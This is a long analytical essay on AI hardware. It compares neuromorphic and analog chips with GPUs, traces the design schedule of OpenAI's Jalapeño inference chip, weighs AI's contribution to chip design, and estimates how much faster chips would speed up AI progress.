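Suppose the threshold is 10, the total halves at every step, and the neuron has two inputs, A with a weight of 4 and B with a weight of 7.

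| Step | Incoming spikes | Running total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 4 | none |
| 2 | none | 2 | none |
| 3 | A and B | 1 + 4 + 7 = 12 | spike, then reset to 0 |
| 4 | B | 7 | none |

The neuron stores the pattern as two weights, (4, 7), and fires when enough of the pattern arrives close together in time. A spike is either present or absent, so the chip adds the weight instead of multiplying by it. No spikes arrive in step 2, so the chip fetches no weights, whereas an ordinary accelerator would multiply both weights by zero.

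Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, give the ideal gain. If a share ρ of the inputs is zero and the hardware skips all of them, then

speed = speed without skipping / (1 − ρ)

With 90% zeros, the chip could run ten times as fast.

The drawback is low precision, because each spike carries only one bit and a neuron needs several time steps to represent a graded value. Over T steps it can fire from 0 to T times, which gives T + 1 possible values. Matching the precision of a 3-bit number therefore takes 7 steps, and matching that of an 8-bit number takes 255. The chip may also have to fetch the same weight again for every spike.

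### TrueNorth and Loihi 2

TrueNorth has a million neurons and 256 million connections in 4,096 cores. Semiconductor Engineering reports that Samsung made it with 28-nanometre technology. Patel and Singh put its power use at about 65 milliwatts, roughly 1/3,000 of what Taalas's HC1 card uses.

In IBM's best-known demonstration, TrueNorth detected people and vehicles in street video at 30 frames a second. IBM also reported that the chip used 176,000 times less energy per signal than an ordinary processor simulating the same spiking network. But anyone analysing video on an ordinary processor would use a non-spiking network, so the ratio doesn't show that TrueNorth was the better choice for the job.

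Intel's Loihi 2 is more flexible. Its 120 cores can send whole numbers of up to 32 bits instead of bare spikes, and they still send only nonzero messages. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used it to run a language model with 370 million weights. The weights in the model's layers are limited to +1, 0 and −1 times a scaling factor, and a fixed-size memory replaces the key-value cache. The team spread the model's 24 blocks over 24 chips.

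The main comparison was with Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small GPU for robots and other devices, which ran a transformer with 400 million weights. The table also shows an H100 running the same model as Loihi 2. All the figures are for one user and a text of 1,000 tokens.

| | Loihi 2, 24 chips | Jetson | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens written per second | 41.5 | 14.9 | 13.3 |
| Energy per token written (millijoules) | 405 | 719 | 10,100 |
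| Prompt tokens read per second | 6,632 | 1,620 | 13,100 |
| Energy per token read (millijoules) | 3.7 | 7.8 | 5.3 |

The H100's speed of 13 tokens a second is a poor measure of what GPUs can do. In 16-bit numbers the model takes up 0.74 gigabytes, which an H100 can read from memory about 4,500 times a second, so the GPU must have spent nearly all its time on software overhead.

The Jetson is a fairer comparison because both systems are meant for low-power use, but several things still favoured Loihi 2. Intel made Loihi 2 with newer technology than the Jetson's 8-nanometre chip, and the Jetson ran its model in 16-bit numbers, while Loihi 2 used 8-bit weights. The team also left out the layers that convert between tokens and numbers, which would need about seven more chips.

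The model averaged 39.6% on six multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score about 33%. Qwen2-500M, an ordinary model of similar size, scored 51.1%. Abreu and colleagues attribute this gap to Qwen2's better training, and a transformer closer to their model in size and training scored only 41.1%. A user choosing a small model today would still get a much better one on the Jetson.

Capacity is a bigger obstacle. Each Loihi 2 chip held about 15 million weights, so a model with a trillion weights would need about 65,000 of them, compared with 2,000 Groq 3 chips. Hala Point, Intel's largest Loihi 2 system, has 1,152 chips.

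### Projections for Loihi 2

Richter and colleagues retrained a model of this type so that small values become exactly zero, which removes up to 76% of its multiply-adds with little loss of quality. They project that Loihi 2 would then generate text 5.4 times as fast and process input 3.5 times as fast as with the original model. They also project up to 37 times the speed and a sixteenth of the energy of a transformer on an edge GPU (a small one like the Jetson).

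The factor of 37 seems to depend on a short prompt. In Abreu and colleagues' tests with a 500-token prompt, Loihi 2 processed the prompt 10.6 times as fast as the Jetson did with a Qwen model, and multiplying that by 3.5 gives 37. With 8,000 tokens, the Jetson made much better use of its hardware and Loihi 2 was 1.7 times as fast, so the same calculation gives a factor of 6.

Projections for these chips have also been too optimistic before. Abreu and colleagues estimated from tests on one chip that their model would use 59 millijoules per generated token, but it used 405 when measured on 24 chips, almost seven times as much. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) and *SpikeMLLM* (2026) both credit Loihi 2 with up to ten times less energy and four times the throughput of edge GPUs. Those figures are closer to the single-chip estimates than to the 24-chip measurements.

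### NorthPole: ordinary networks, no spikes

NorthPole keeps memory beside the circuits that do the arithmetic but works with ordinary 8-bit, 4-bit or 2-bit numbers. Modha, who led the project at IBM, said his team was "driven not so much by neuroscience" as by the mathematical potential of the design.

NorthPole has 256 cores and 224 megabytes of memory, close to the 230 megabytes on Groq's first chip. GlobalFoundries makes NorthPole with 12-nanometre technology. During inference, all the weights and intermediate results stay on the chip.

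The fairest comparison here is one IBM published in 2023, because NorthPole and a GPU made with similar 12-nanometre technology both ran ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network. NorthPole processed 25 times as many images per joule and returned each result 22 times faster. According to Patel and Singh, NorthPole is up to five times as energy-efficient as the much newer H100 at image recognition. However, ResNet-50 fits on one NorthPole chip because it has only about 25 million weights, and most language models are too large to fit.

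DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, report two results with language models:

| | 3 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| NorthPole cards | 16 | 84 |
| Time per token for each user (milliseconds) | under 1 | 2.8 |
| Tokens per second in total | 28,356 | 10,341 |
| Card energy per token (joules) | 0.024 | about 0.4 |

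The last row is calculated from the cards' power, assuming that each of the 84 cards drew the 50 watts IBM allotted to it. The larger model has 2.7 times as many weights but uses about 17 times as much energy per token, partly because it does more of its arithmetic in 8-bit numbers and partly because many of its cards are idle. A token passes through about 80 stages in turn, and the memory has room for only 28 users with contexts of 2,048 tokens. Each user has one token in progress at a time, so at most about a third of the stages can be busy while the system is generating text.

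The model kept its accuracy, averaging 56.8 on 19 benchmarks compared with 56.4 for the original. But adapting it to the chip's low-precision numbers took up to two weeks on eight H100 GPUs.

DeBole and colleagues don't compare this system with a GPU. The system, including its six servers, drew 10 kilowatts, or about one joule per token. By the bandwidth calculation used for the HC1, a single Ironwood TPU could serve 28 users of a model this size at up to about 550 tokens a second each, compared with 357 on NorthPole. Even at half that speed, and with the rest of its server raising the power draw from 600 to 1,200 watts, the TPU would use about a sixth of the energy per token. This comparison matters to customers, who can only choose between existing chips, but it doesn't show that NorthPole's design is worse, because Ironwood benefits from much newer manufacturing.

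Larger models make the problem worse. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would need 440 NorthPole cards in two racks, whereas Ishikawa (2025) notes in *The Enduring Dominance of Deep Neural Networks* that it runs on a single 80-gigabyte GPU. NorthPole remains a research prototype. In June 2026 Modha shared news of flight tests at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, a use in which low power and quick answers matter more than model size.

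### Multiplying inside the memory cells

Analog in-memory computing goes further by doing the multiplication in the memory cells themselves. Each cell stores a weight as its conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through it, and receives an input as a voltage. The current through the cell is the product of the two. As in Intel's ETANN, the currents add up on a shared wire to give the dot product. If two cells have conductances of 2 and 3 and receive voltages of 1 and 2, the wire carries 2×1 + 3×2 = 8.

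Newer designs often use phase-change memory, whose material can be set to many levels of conductance. This conductance drifts over time, which slowly corrupts the stored weights. The circuits that convert signals between analog and digital also use energy.

A chip from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences uses the drift as part of the calculation. It was tested on reconstructing the folded surface of a brain for medical imaging, using a neural network that models how a system changes over time. Chik (2026), in *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’*, compares it with an Nvidia A100. Newsbeast's *Κινεζικό έξυπνο τσιπ χαρτογραφεί τον εγκέφαλο 478 φορές ταχύτερα* gives the full range as 50 to 478 times faster.

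The chip's lead over other specialised chips is smaller. TRT Haber's *Bilim insanları beyin hızında çalışan çip geliştirdi* puts its lead over advanced ASICs at 4 to 36 times in speed and 12 to 25 times in power. The chip covers only 0.28 square millimetres, about a three-thousandth of the A100's area, and uses older 40-nanometre technology. Its lead is probably this large only because the task matches the physics of its cells and suits a GPU badly. The result is good for brain imaging but provides little evidence about language models.

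Aifer, Belateche and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs*, want to design many more chips this way. Ordinary digital chips spend energy on making their circuits behave predictably. The same input must always give the same output, signals must travel in one direction, and a clock must keep everything in step. A physics-based ASIC drops some of these requirements and uses the circuit's natural behaviour for part of the calculation. A multiplication that takes tens to hundreds of transistors on a digital chip might take only a handful of components.

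They expect such chips to suit image generators that work by removing noise, because randomness is already part of the method. The examples so far are small. One chip solved a type of optimisation problem with 1,440 linked variables over 1,000 times as fast as a CPU, but prototypes like it often lose this speed advantage on larger problems, where moving data on and off the chip takes too long. About half of the authors work at Normal Computing, which develops such chips, so they have an interest in the proposal.

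### The hardware lottery

Hooker argues that ideas win partly because they suit existing hardware, an effect called the hardware lottery. This effect can reinforce itself. A well-suited method gets more computation for the same money, so it produces better results and attracts more researchers. Chip designers then build the next generation of chips for the most widely used method, which increases its advantage.

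Neural networks are her main example. Researchers knew how to train networks with several layers by the late 1980s, but GPUs didn't make large networks affordable until much later, so someone comparing methods in 1995 would have had good reason to call neural networks a failure.

Aifer and colleagues apply the same argument to the present. They think it is no coincidence that the most popular methods consist mainly of matrix multiplication, which GPUs do especially well. They propose designing algorithms and circuits together from the start. This matters because, under Amdahl's law, the overall speedup from a chip is limited by the share of the running time it handles, and a redesigned algorithm can increase that share.

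### Did spiking networks lose the lottery?

There is a good case that GPUs put spiking networks at a disadvantage. Richter and colleagues explain that groups of GPU threads work in lockstep, so a thread that meets a zero has to wait for the others. GPU memory is also built to deliver long blocks of neighbouring data, not scattered pieces. A spiking network with 90% silent neurons might run ten times as fast on ideal hardware but hardly any faster on a GPU. Pan and colleagues write that conventional spiking neurons are also poorly suited to large-scale training, partly because each step depends on the one before and a GPU needs work it can do in parallel.

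Ishikawa argues that spiking networks are weaker. Training them requires tracing errors back through every time step as well as every layer, which takes more computation and memory, and specialised hardware may not fully solve this. Ishikawa also criticises quantum machine learning, where a common method needs two runs of the circuit for each parameter. A model with 370 million parameters would need 740 million runs for one update, while an ordinary network needs one pass forwards and one back. Better quantum hardware would reduce the resources each run needs, but not the number of runs.

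Ishikawa also questions the energy savings, citing a study by Yan and colleagues that compared spiking networks with ordinary networks of equivalent precision. Over windows of 5 to 10 time steps, the spiking networks used less energy only if neurons fired in fewer than 6.4% of steps, which works out at 0.3 to 0.6 spikes per neuron per window. Above this level, moving data for each spike uses more energy than the network saves on arithmetic.

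Some tasks may well meet this condition, especially when a sensor is quiet most of the time. Neuroscience News' *Neuromorphic Chip Decodes Brain’s Emotion Waves* (2026) describes a spiking design that reads emotions from brain waves using 97.5% less energy than standard models. Language models are much more active, with about 36% of possible spikes occurring in *SpikingBrain2.0*. Its neurons encode numbers differently from those in Yan's study, so the 6.4% threshold is only a rough guide.

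Some of Ishikawa's arguments are weaker than others. Ishikawa argues that copying the brain is a mistake because people learn more slowly than neural networks, but a spiking chip doesn't have to copy the brain's learning speed. Ishikawa also argues that spikes carry too little information for language. Yet Pan and colleagues converted the transformer Qwen3-4B into *SpikingBrain2.0*, a model with 5 billion weights that keeps more than 95% of the original's average benchmark score. They simplified the neurons and used spikes to encode 8-bit numbers, so the model is close to an ordinary low-precision network. Simulations suggest that the spikes would cut a chip's power by 46.5% compared with a plain 8-bit design. That saving is useful but less than a factor of two, and nobody has measured it on a real chip.

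The history of the chips is also evidence against pure spikes. IBM switched from spikes to ordinary numbers, and Intel added messages that carry whole numbers. Both companies could choose their own hardware, so GPUs being unsuitable for spikes can't explain these decisions. The lottery may still have had an indirect effect, since both companies wanted to run the kinds of networks that had already succeeded on GPUs.

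Spikes seem to be a weaker way to represent numbers, at least for language, but the broader idea of skipping inactive parts of a network has succeeded in a form that suits GPUs. A mixture-of-experts model leaves most of its weights unused for each token, skipping them in large blocks instead of one neuron at a time. Finer skipping might save more, and the hardware lottery is a plausible reason why few people have tried it at scale.

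### Have these chips affected the pace of AI?

Brain-inspired chips have so far had almost no effect on the pace of AI progress. Even the largest spiking-style models were trained on GPUs. *SpikingBrain* (2025) describes models with 7 billion and 76 billion weights, trained on hundreds of GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX. Patel and Singh conclude that no current neuromorphic chip can run a leading language model, and that the realistic use for now is small models on devices. IBM's Geoffrey Burr told Semiconductor Engineering around 2015 that it would be clear within five years whether hardware like TrueNorth would accelerate machine learning. More than ten years later, GPUs and TPUs still do nearly all of this work.

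For inference, convincing evidence would come from an independent test with a current open model of perhaps 30 billion weights or more. The brain-inspired system would have to match a current GPU or TPU in accuracy and waiting time, and use several times less energy per token when both serve as many users as they can. The energy measurement would have to include the servers. A useful first step would be to run Richter and colleagues' sparse model on Loihi 2 and measure how much of the projected 5.4-fold gain the chip achieves.

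A training result would matter more, because it would also test the lottery argument. If a chip that skips individual zeros could train a sparse network to match a good transformer at a fraction of the cost, researchers would have reason to explore methods that are too expensive on GPUs. None of these chips has come close to training a model of that size.

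## OpenAI's own chip and the time a new chip takes

In October 2025 OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom agreed to deploy 10 gigawatts of accelerators that OpenAI would design. The first, an inference chip called Jalapeño, was running language models in the laboratory by June 2026. OpenAI wants it to serve leading models to millions of users, which no brain-inspired chip has come close to doing. The dates of its main design stages are public, and they help show how long a new chip takes and how much of that time AI can save.

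### The agreement and the design

Under the agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced, Broadcom was to start installing racks in the second half of 2026 and finish by the end of 2029. Engineers sent the first chip's finished design to the factory, a step called tape-out, a month after the announcement.

*OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), written for SemiAnalysis after a visit to OpenAI's laboratory, is the most detailed outside account of the chip. A system of 128 chips draws about 160 kilowatts. At that rate, 10 gigawatts would power about 8 million chips, not counting the power needed for cooling.

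Jalapeño has one large compute die, which TSMC makes with 3-nanometre technology, and uses HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory. An improved version of the chip does 13,400 trillion operations a second with 4-bit numbers and reads 15.4 terabytes a second from memory. It therefore needs to do 870 operations per byte to reach its peak speed, while Google's TPU 8i needs 1,174, so Jalapeño is somewhat better balanced for decode. Its systolic arrays are smaller than the TPU's and waste less space on awkwardly sized matrices.

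Nvidia and Cerebras now pair different chips for prefill (reading the prompt) and decode (writing the response), but OpenAI runs both phases on the same chips. The balance between the two phases changes as users move from chatbots to agents, so a fixed split would leave one group of chips idle at times. Shan and colleagues conclude that Jalapeño is a general inference chip rather than one tailored to OpenAI's models.

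### How good is it?

OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares the chip with Nvidia's GB200 on the first model in the table and with the GB300 on the other two.

| Model | Peak work per watt, relative to Nvidia | Top speed for one user, Jalapeño (tokens per second) | Top speed for one user, Nvidia (tokens per second) | Work per watt at Nvidia's top speed, relative to Nvidia |
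|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1.9 times | 1,459 | 535 | 54 times |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.7 times | 700 | 169 | 104 times |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.5 times | 694 | 182 | 56 times |

The advantage in the last column is so large because the Nvidia system reaches its top speed only when it serves one user at a time, whereas Jalapeño can serve a large batch at that speed. For customers who can wait, the advantage is the 1.5 to 1.9 times in the second column.

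That advantage also depends on measuring performance per watt instead of per chip. OpenAI divided each result by the chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,400 for the GB300. Per chip, the GB300 does about 20% more work on DeepSeek R1. OpenAI is short of electricity for its data centres, so it has reason to compare performance per watt, but a company short of chips might prefer the GB300.

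Nvidia's Rubin is a fairer comparison because it also uses HBM4. Shan and colleagues find that Jalapeño generates more tokens per megawatt than Rubin did in early tests, and about as many per dollar. They expect Jalapeño to generate more per dollar once it uses speculative decoding, as Rubin already did in those tests. OpenAI supplied all the figures for Jalapeño, though Shan and colleagues watched the benchmark runs. The requests were single prompts of about 8,000 tokens. Long agent tasks put more strain on memory and on the software that manages the caches, so Jalapeño's lead on those tasks is unknown.

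### What had been deployed by late 2026

OpenAI was still preparing its first deployment in late 2026. In August it expected to have only a limited number of systems in place that year, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). On 1 December The Information reported that OpenAI was negotiating to put about 300 megawatts of the chips in one data centre. Reuters could not verify this, according to CNA's *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips*. The 300 megawatts would be about 240,000 chips, or 3% of the 10 gigawatts. Shan and colleagues expect most of the first generation's output to come at the end of 2027.

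Other large companies are further along. The table draws on Tom's Hardware, Kumari's *Beyond Nvidia* (2026), and IT之家's *微软自研芯片 Maia 200 投入生产* (2026).

| Company | Chip | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Trainium | Over 1 million chips deployed by December 2025, when Trainium3 became available; Trainium4 due in late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Meta | MTIA | Hundreds of thousands of chips running inference for Facebook and Instagram; in March 2026 Meta announced four more generations for deployment through 2027 |
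| Microsoft | Maia | Maia 200 in use since January 2026 and in volume production by November; Maia 300 announced in October, with large deployments planned for 2027 |

Several of these projects started badly. Microsoft's first Maia reportedly suited image processing better than generative AI and never ran AI services at scale. Tesla closed its Dojo chip project in 2025 after years of work. Shan and colleagues say that Meta's and Microsoft's programmes have not become established. That seems too harsh given the number of MTIA chips in use, though it may be fair for large language models.

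Nvidia still has about 70% of the AI chip market, by Tom's Hardware's figures, and servers with custom chips make up 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026. Shipments of custom chips are growing by 44.6% a year and those of GPUs by 16.1%. If both rates held and GPUs made up the rest of the market, custom chips would catch up in

ln(72.2 / 27.8) / ln(1.446 / 1.161) ≈ 4.3 years

That would be around 2030. The research firm Omdia expects custom chips to outsell GPUs by volume as soon as 2028, according to The Daily Upside's *Broadcom Emerges as Anthropic IPO’s Big Winner*. Reaching that point by 2028 would require the gap in growth rates to widen considerably, unless Omdia's count includes many small chips.

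### What a laboratory gains, and what it still shares

A laboratory that designs its own chip knows more about its future models than any supplier does, so it can choose the amount of memory, the number formats and the links between chips to suit them. Microsoft (2026) makes the same case for designing its chips, models and applications together. OpenAI seems to have used this knowledge mainly to avoid waiting time that affects all language models, since Jalapeño also performs well on models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi.

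The laboratory also pays a lower margin. At the gross margins assumed earlier, 70% for Nvidia and 50% for Broadcom, a chip that costs $100 to make sells for $333 from Nvidia or $200 from Broadcom. The laboratory saves 40%, but has to pay for the design. If developing the chip and its software cost, say, $1 billion, that would add about $4,200 to the cost of each chip in a run of 240,000, but only $125 in a run of 8 million. Kumari therefore warns that a custom chip isn't automatically cheaper.

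Control of supply is the weakest of the three benefits. OpenAI no longer has to wait for Nvidia to allocate GPUs to it, but both companies rely on TSMC, which also manufactures for Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. They also compete for TSMC's advanced packaging, the process that joins the processor to its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In 2025 Tom's Hardware described this packaging as a bottleneck, with Nvidia and AMD taking much of the capacity. The research firm TrendForce reports that all three HBM makers have committed their capacity through 2027. OpenAI therefore still buys from every supplier it can, including Nvidia, and plans to add Google's TPUs.

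### From specification to volume production

A leading-edge chip usually takes two to three years from concept to tape-out, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*. OpenAI (2026) says Jalapeño took nine months from initial design to tape-out. Shan and colleagues count from mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team, and get about 16 months. The table combines the two accounts, so some of the dates are approximate.

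| Stage | What happens | Jalapeño |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Engineers choose the workloads, memory and power limit | Mid-2024 to early 2025, including hiring |
| Design and verification | They describe the circuits in code, check them in simulation, then place and wire them | Early 2025 to November 2025 |
| Manufacturing and packaging | The factory makes the masks, prints the wafers and joins the dies to their memory | November 2025 to about May 2026 |
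| Bring-up and qualification | Engineers run software on the first chips, find faults and test reliability | About May 2026 to the end of 2026 |
| Volume production | Factories and data centres scale up | 2027, mostly towards the end |

Most of the cost before volume production is engineers' pay and design software. Dally and colleagues put this cost at $20 million or more for a typical ASIC in 2008, and Etched estimated $50 million to $100 million in 2024. If an estimate excludes masks, their cost must be added. A set of 70 costs about $20 million at $280,000 per mask, the price implied by Liu and colleagues' estimate.

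Mistakes in the silicon become much more expensive to fix after tape-out, because each correction requires new masks and another trip through the factory. Software faults take only hours or days to fix. In 2026, OpenAI sent the factory an improved version of Jalapeño that should do about 25% more work per watt. If it takes as long as the first version did, the new chips will arrive about six months after tape-out. Late design changes also cause delays. Tom's Hardware reports that Microsoft's Maia 200 slipped by about six months, partly because OpenAI had asked for changes to the design.

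### Models that arrive after the chip

Most first-generation Jalapeño chips will be made in late 2027, about 41 months after work on the chip began. If the leader on Epoch AI's capabilities index keeps changing every seven weeks, it will have changed about 25 times over those 41 months. A chip that then works for four years will still be running models in 2031, seven years after engineers began specifying it.

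All three public models in OpenAI's tests came out after work on the chip had begun, and Kimi K2.5 came out two months after tape-out. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi also use the compressed attention described earlier, and OpenAI had no code of its own for this until it prepared the benchmark. The models run well on Jalapeño because it is programmable. OpenAI only had to predict that future models would still consist mainly of matrix multiplications and be limited by memory access.

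This flexibility has limits. Each new family of models needs new kernels, the low-level programs that carry out operations such as attention on a particular chip. A method that moved far more data to and from memory per operation would run slowly even with well-written kernels, because the chip's memory bandwidth is fixed at tape-out.

### What AI has contributed to chip design

In the best-known claim, Google researchers reported in *Nature* in 2021 that a reinforcement-learning program could arrange the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, with results comparable to or better than those of human engineers, who can take months. Google has used the method on its TPUs. In 2023 a group at the University of California, San Diego rebuilt the method and found that it often did worse than commercial software and simulated annealing, an older technique that tries random changes and mostly keeps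 the improvements. Google's researchers replied that the group had skipped pre-training, in which the program practises on other chips, and had used far less computing power.

Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute because Google's TPU designs are confidential. Even if Google is right, faster placement saves at most a few months of the several years a new chip takes, because placement is only one step in the design stage.

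In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its models had helped redesign Jalapeño's arithmetic circuits, starting with o3-mini in early 2025. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. The team estimates that the models' changes shrank the vector unit's circuits by 13% and the matrix unit's by 10%. Shan and colleagues had reported 8% for the vector unit in August. If vector units took up 10% of the die and matrix units 30%, savings of 13% and 10% would free only about 4% of the die.

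The work with AMD is stronger evidence, because AMD's engineers had already optimised the circuits heavily. OpenAI claims an improvement of up to 14% in a combined measure of power, performance and area for parts of AMD's flagship GPU, but gives no average. It says the improvement represents about a year of normal progress in under five months. AMD has put some of the changes into a design it sent for manufacture, which is a real test of their usefulness.

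OpenAI also had its models design two small processors from written requirements. The models scored higher at this than at improving the existing designs, but unlike a commercial chip designer, they could leave out features that the tests didn't measure and use up to 16 times the original area.

AI may have helped most with software. OpenAI used its coding agent to get three models it hadn't planned for running at high performance on Jalapeño within two months. For selected parts of GPT-OSS, kernels written by AI ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by experts. Writing software this way could weaken Nvidia's software advantage and make new chips useful much sooner after they arrive.

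It is hard to say how much AI shortened Jalapeño's schedule. OpenAI also spent heavily, relied on Broadcom's experience and hired veterans of Google's TPU team, including the head of its hardware programme, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans to buy Google’s chips as part of its AI build-out* reports. Google had its first TPU running in data centres within 15 months, long before AI could help, although that chip was much simpler.

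AI helps far less with the stages after tape-out. It can write test software and help find faults, but wafers still have to go through the factory step by step, and reliability tests require running chips for a long time. Of Jalapeño's 41 months, about 25 come after tape-out. If AI had cut the first 16 months to eight, most of the chips would have arrived after 33 months instead of 41. Even if design had taken no time, they would have taken about 25 months, an overall speed-up of only 1.6 times.

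Nvidia's experience also suggests that a quick design alone doesn't get a chip shipped quickly. Rubin taped out one month before Jalapeño, but Nvidia was starting to ship complete systems in August 2026, when OpenAI had only engineering samples.

### Would every new method get its own chip?

Some posters on online forums go further. They argue that custom hardware can make a narrow AI application 10 to 1,000 times faster, but that designing it takes too long and costs too much. If AI did most of the design work, they say, a successor to the transformer could have its own chip within a year, and that chip would make the new method even better.

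The upper part of that range depends on a weak baseline. One version of the argument multiplies a 1.5-fold gain from better software, a 5- to 10-fold gain from GPUs over CPUs, and a 15- to 30-fold gain from TPUs, for a total of roughly 100 to 400. But in Google's 2017 tests, the TPU was about 15 times as fast as a GPU and 29 times as fast as a CPU. The 29 already includes the GPU's gain over the CPU, so multiplying by 5 to 10 counts that gain twice. Without the double counting, the total is about 1.5 × 29 = 44.

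Sorting, another example from the same discussion, has a similar problem. Bubble sort, a simple method that swaps neighbouring numbers if they are in the wrong order, takes about a million steps to sort 1,000 numbers. A chip with a comparison circuit between every pair of neighbouring memory cells needs only about 1,000 steps. That is a thousandfold gain over bubble sort, but only a tenfold gain over a good sorting program, which needs about 10,000 steps.

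Today's baseline is higher again, because GPUs already have matrix units. Jalapeño does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Blackwell GPUs in large batches, and Microsoft claims up to 1.7 times for Maia 200 over leading GPU systems. Gains are larger on work that GPUs do poorly. Taalas's HC1 uses about 45 times less energy per token than a TPU serving a single user, and the Chinese brain-imaging chip was at least 50 times as fast as a GPU. The range of 10 to 1,000 is therefore plausible for a method that runs poorly on GPUs, or for customers who need extreme speed, but much too high for another method built on matrix multiplication.

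The formula used for Taalas shows how much faster design would help. If a method stays in use for m months after its invention and a dedicated chip takes t months to reach its first deployment, the chip pays for itself only if

advantage per dollar > 48 / (m − t)

Jalapeño's planned schedule gives a t of 29 months, 16 for design and 13 from tape-out to first deployment.

| Months the method stays in use | Advantage needed, current schedule | Advantage needed, design time halved | Advantage needed, no design time |
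|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Never pays | 16 times | 4.4 times |
| 36 | 6.9 times | 3.2 times | 2.1 times |
| 60 | 1.5 times | 1.2 times | 1.02 times |

Faster design makes the most difference for methods that last two or three years. A chip with a twofold advantage is worth building on the current schedule only if its method lasts at least 53 months, but 37 months would be enough if design took no time. Even then, the first chips would arrive 13 months after the method, and large numbers of them about a year later, so manufacturing time alone would rule out the forum's hope of a new chip within a year.

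Taalas's two-month process avoids much of this delay, but it only puts new weights into a design the chip already supports. A new method would usually need different circuits.

Researchers would also have to show on GPUs that a method is worth building a chip for before anyone paid for one. The methods that would gain most from their own hardware are those that GPUs run badly, so they are also the hardest to prove in advance. Faster design could help by making it cheap enough to build a small test chip for an unproven idea.

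## How much a faster chip speeds up AI progress

The world's AI computing power already grows severalfold every year, so a chip that does ten times as much work per dollar mostly gives companies computing power sooner, rather than making AI progress ten times faster. How much sooner depends on the growth rate and on how much of the AI work the chip can do.

### Better chips and more spending

Computing power grows because companies spend more on chips and each dollar buys more performance. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the total computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If both rates applied to the same period, spending would have grown by a factor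 of 2.5 / 1.49 ≈ 1.7 a year.

The two factors multiply, so their shares of the growth have to be compared on a log scale, as with the doublings in Nvidia's thousandfold gain. The share from better chips is

ln 1.49 / ln 2.5 ≈ 0.44

or a little over two fifths. The confidence interval for performance per dollar gives a range of 34% to 55%.

This estimate mixes different periods and units. The 49% stops at the end of 2025 and counts bit-operations (operations multiplied by the number of bits in each number) per inflation-adjusted dollar. The 2.5 runs into 2026 and measures total computing power. Epoch AI also lists spending and performance per dollar for each quarter, and adding these up gives a split with matching periods and units:

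| Change in yearly sales | Total computing power | Spending | Performance per dollar | Share of growth from better chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | 3.8 times | 3.1 times | 1.2 times | 15% |
| 2024 to 2025 | 3.1 times | 1.6 times | 1.9 times | 57% |
| 2023 to 2025 | 11.9 times | 5.0 times | 2.4 times | 35% |

Two fifths is therefore a reasonable average, but the share varies a lot from year to year. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs.

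Custom chips contributed much less than Blackwell. Google's TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 accounted for 7% of the spending in 2025 and 18% of the computing power. If Google and Amazon had spent that money on the average mix of other chips, the year's total computing power would have been about 12% lower, which is roughly seven weeks of growth. That estimate may be too high, since it again compares Google's and Amazon's costs with Nvidia's sale prices.

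### What a one-off gain is worth in years

Suppose total computing power grows g-fold a year, and a new chip suddenly multiplies it by k. Without the chip, companies would have reached the same level after t years, where

g^t = k, so t = ln k / ln g

With k = 10 and g = 2.5, t is 2.5 years in the best case, where all spending moves to the new chip. If only a fifth of spending moves, total compute grows by a factor of 0.8 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8, a gain of 1.1 years. The table shows the years gained in other cases, all with g = 2.5.

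| Gain per dollar | All spending moves | Half moves | A fifth moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 times | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 10 times | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 100 times | 5.0 | 4.3 | 3.3 |

The last two columns assume that the extra computing power is as useful to a company as any other computing power. That isn't true of a chip that only runs finished models if the company needs inference and training in fixed proportions. Suppose inference takes a fifth of the budget. An inference chip that is ten times better then does the same work for 2% of the budget, and by Amdahl's law the company can do 1 / (0.8 + 0.02) = 1.22 times as much of both. That is worth less than three months, compared with 1.1 years in the table. The real value is probably in between, because a company with cheap inference would find more uses for it.

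The gain also takes time to arrive because companies keep using their old chips. When sales grow 2.5-fold a year, chips sold in the last year supply about 60% of all computing power. If every chip sold from now on were ten times better, total computing power would be 6.4 times its expected level after one year and 8.6 times after two. The gain after two years would equal 2.3 years of normal growth, compared with 2.5 years for the full tenfold improvement.

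Sales of the narrowest chips are still too small to speed up AI progress much. Cerebras expects revenue of about $950 million in 2026, equal to 0.4% of annual spending on AI chips at the late-2025 rate. Even if each of those dollars bought ten times as much computing power as usual, the extra computing power would put the world only two weeks ahead.

### Why progress moves forward only once

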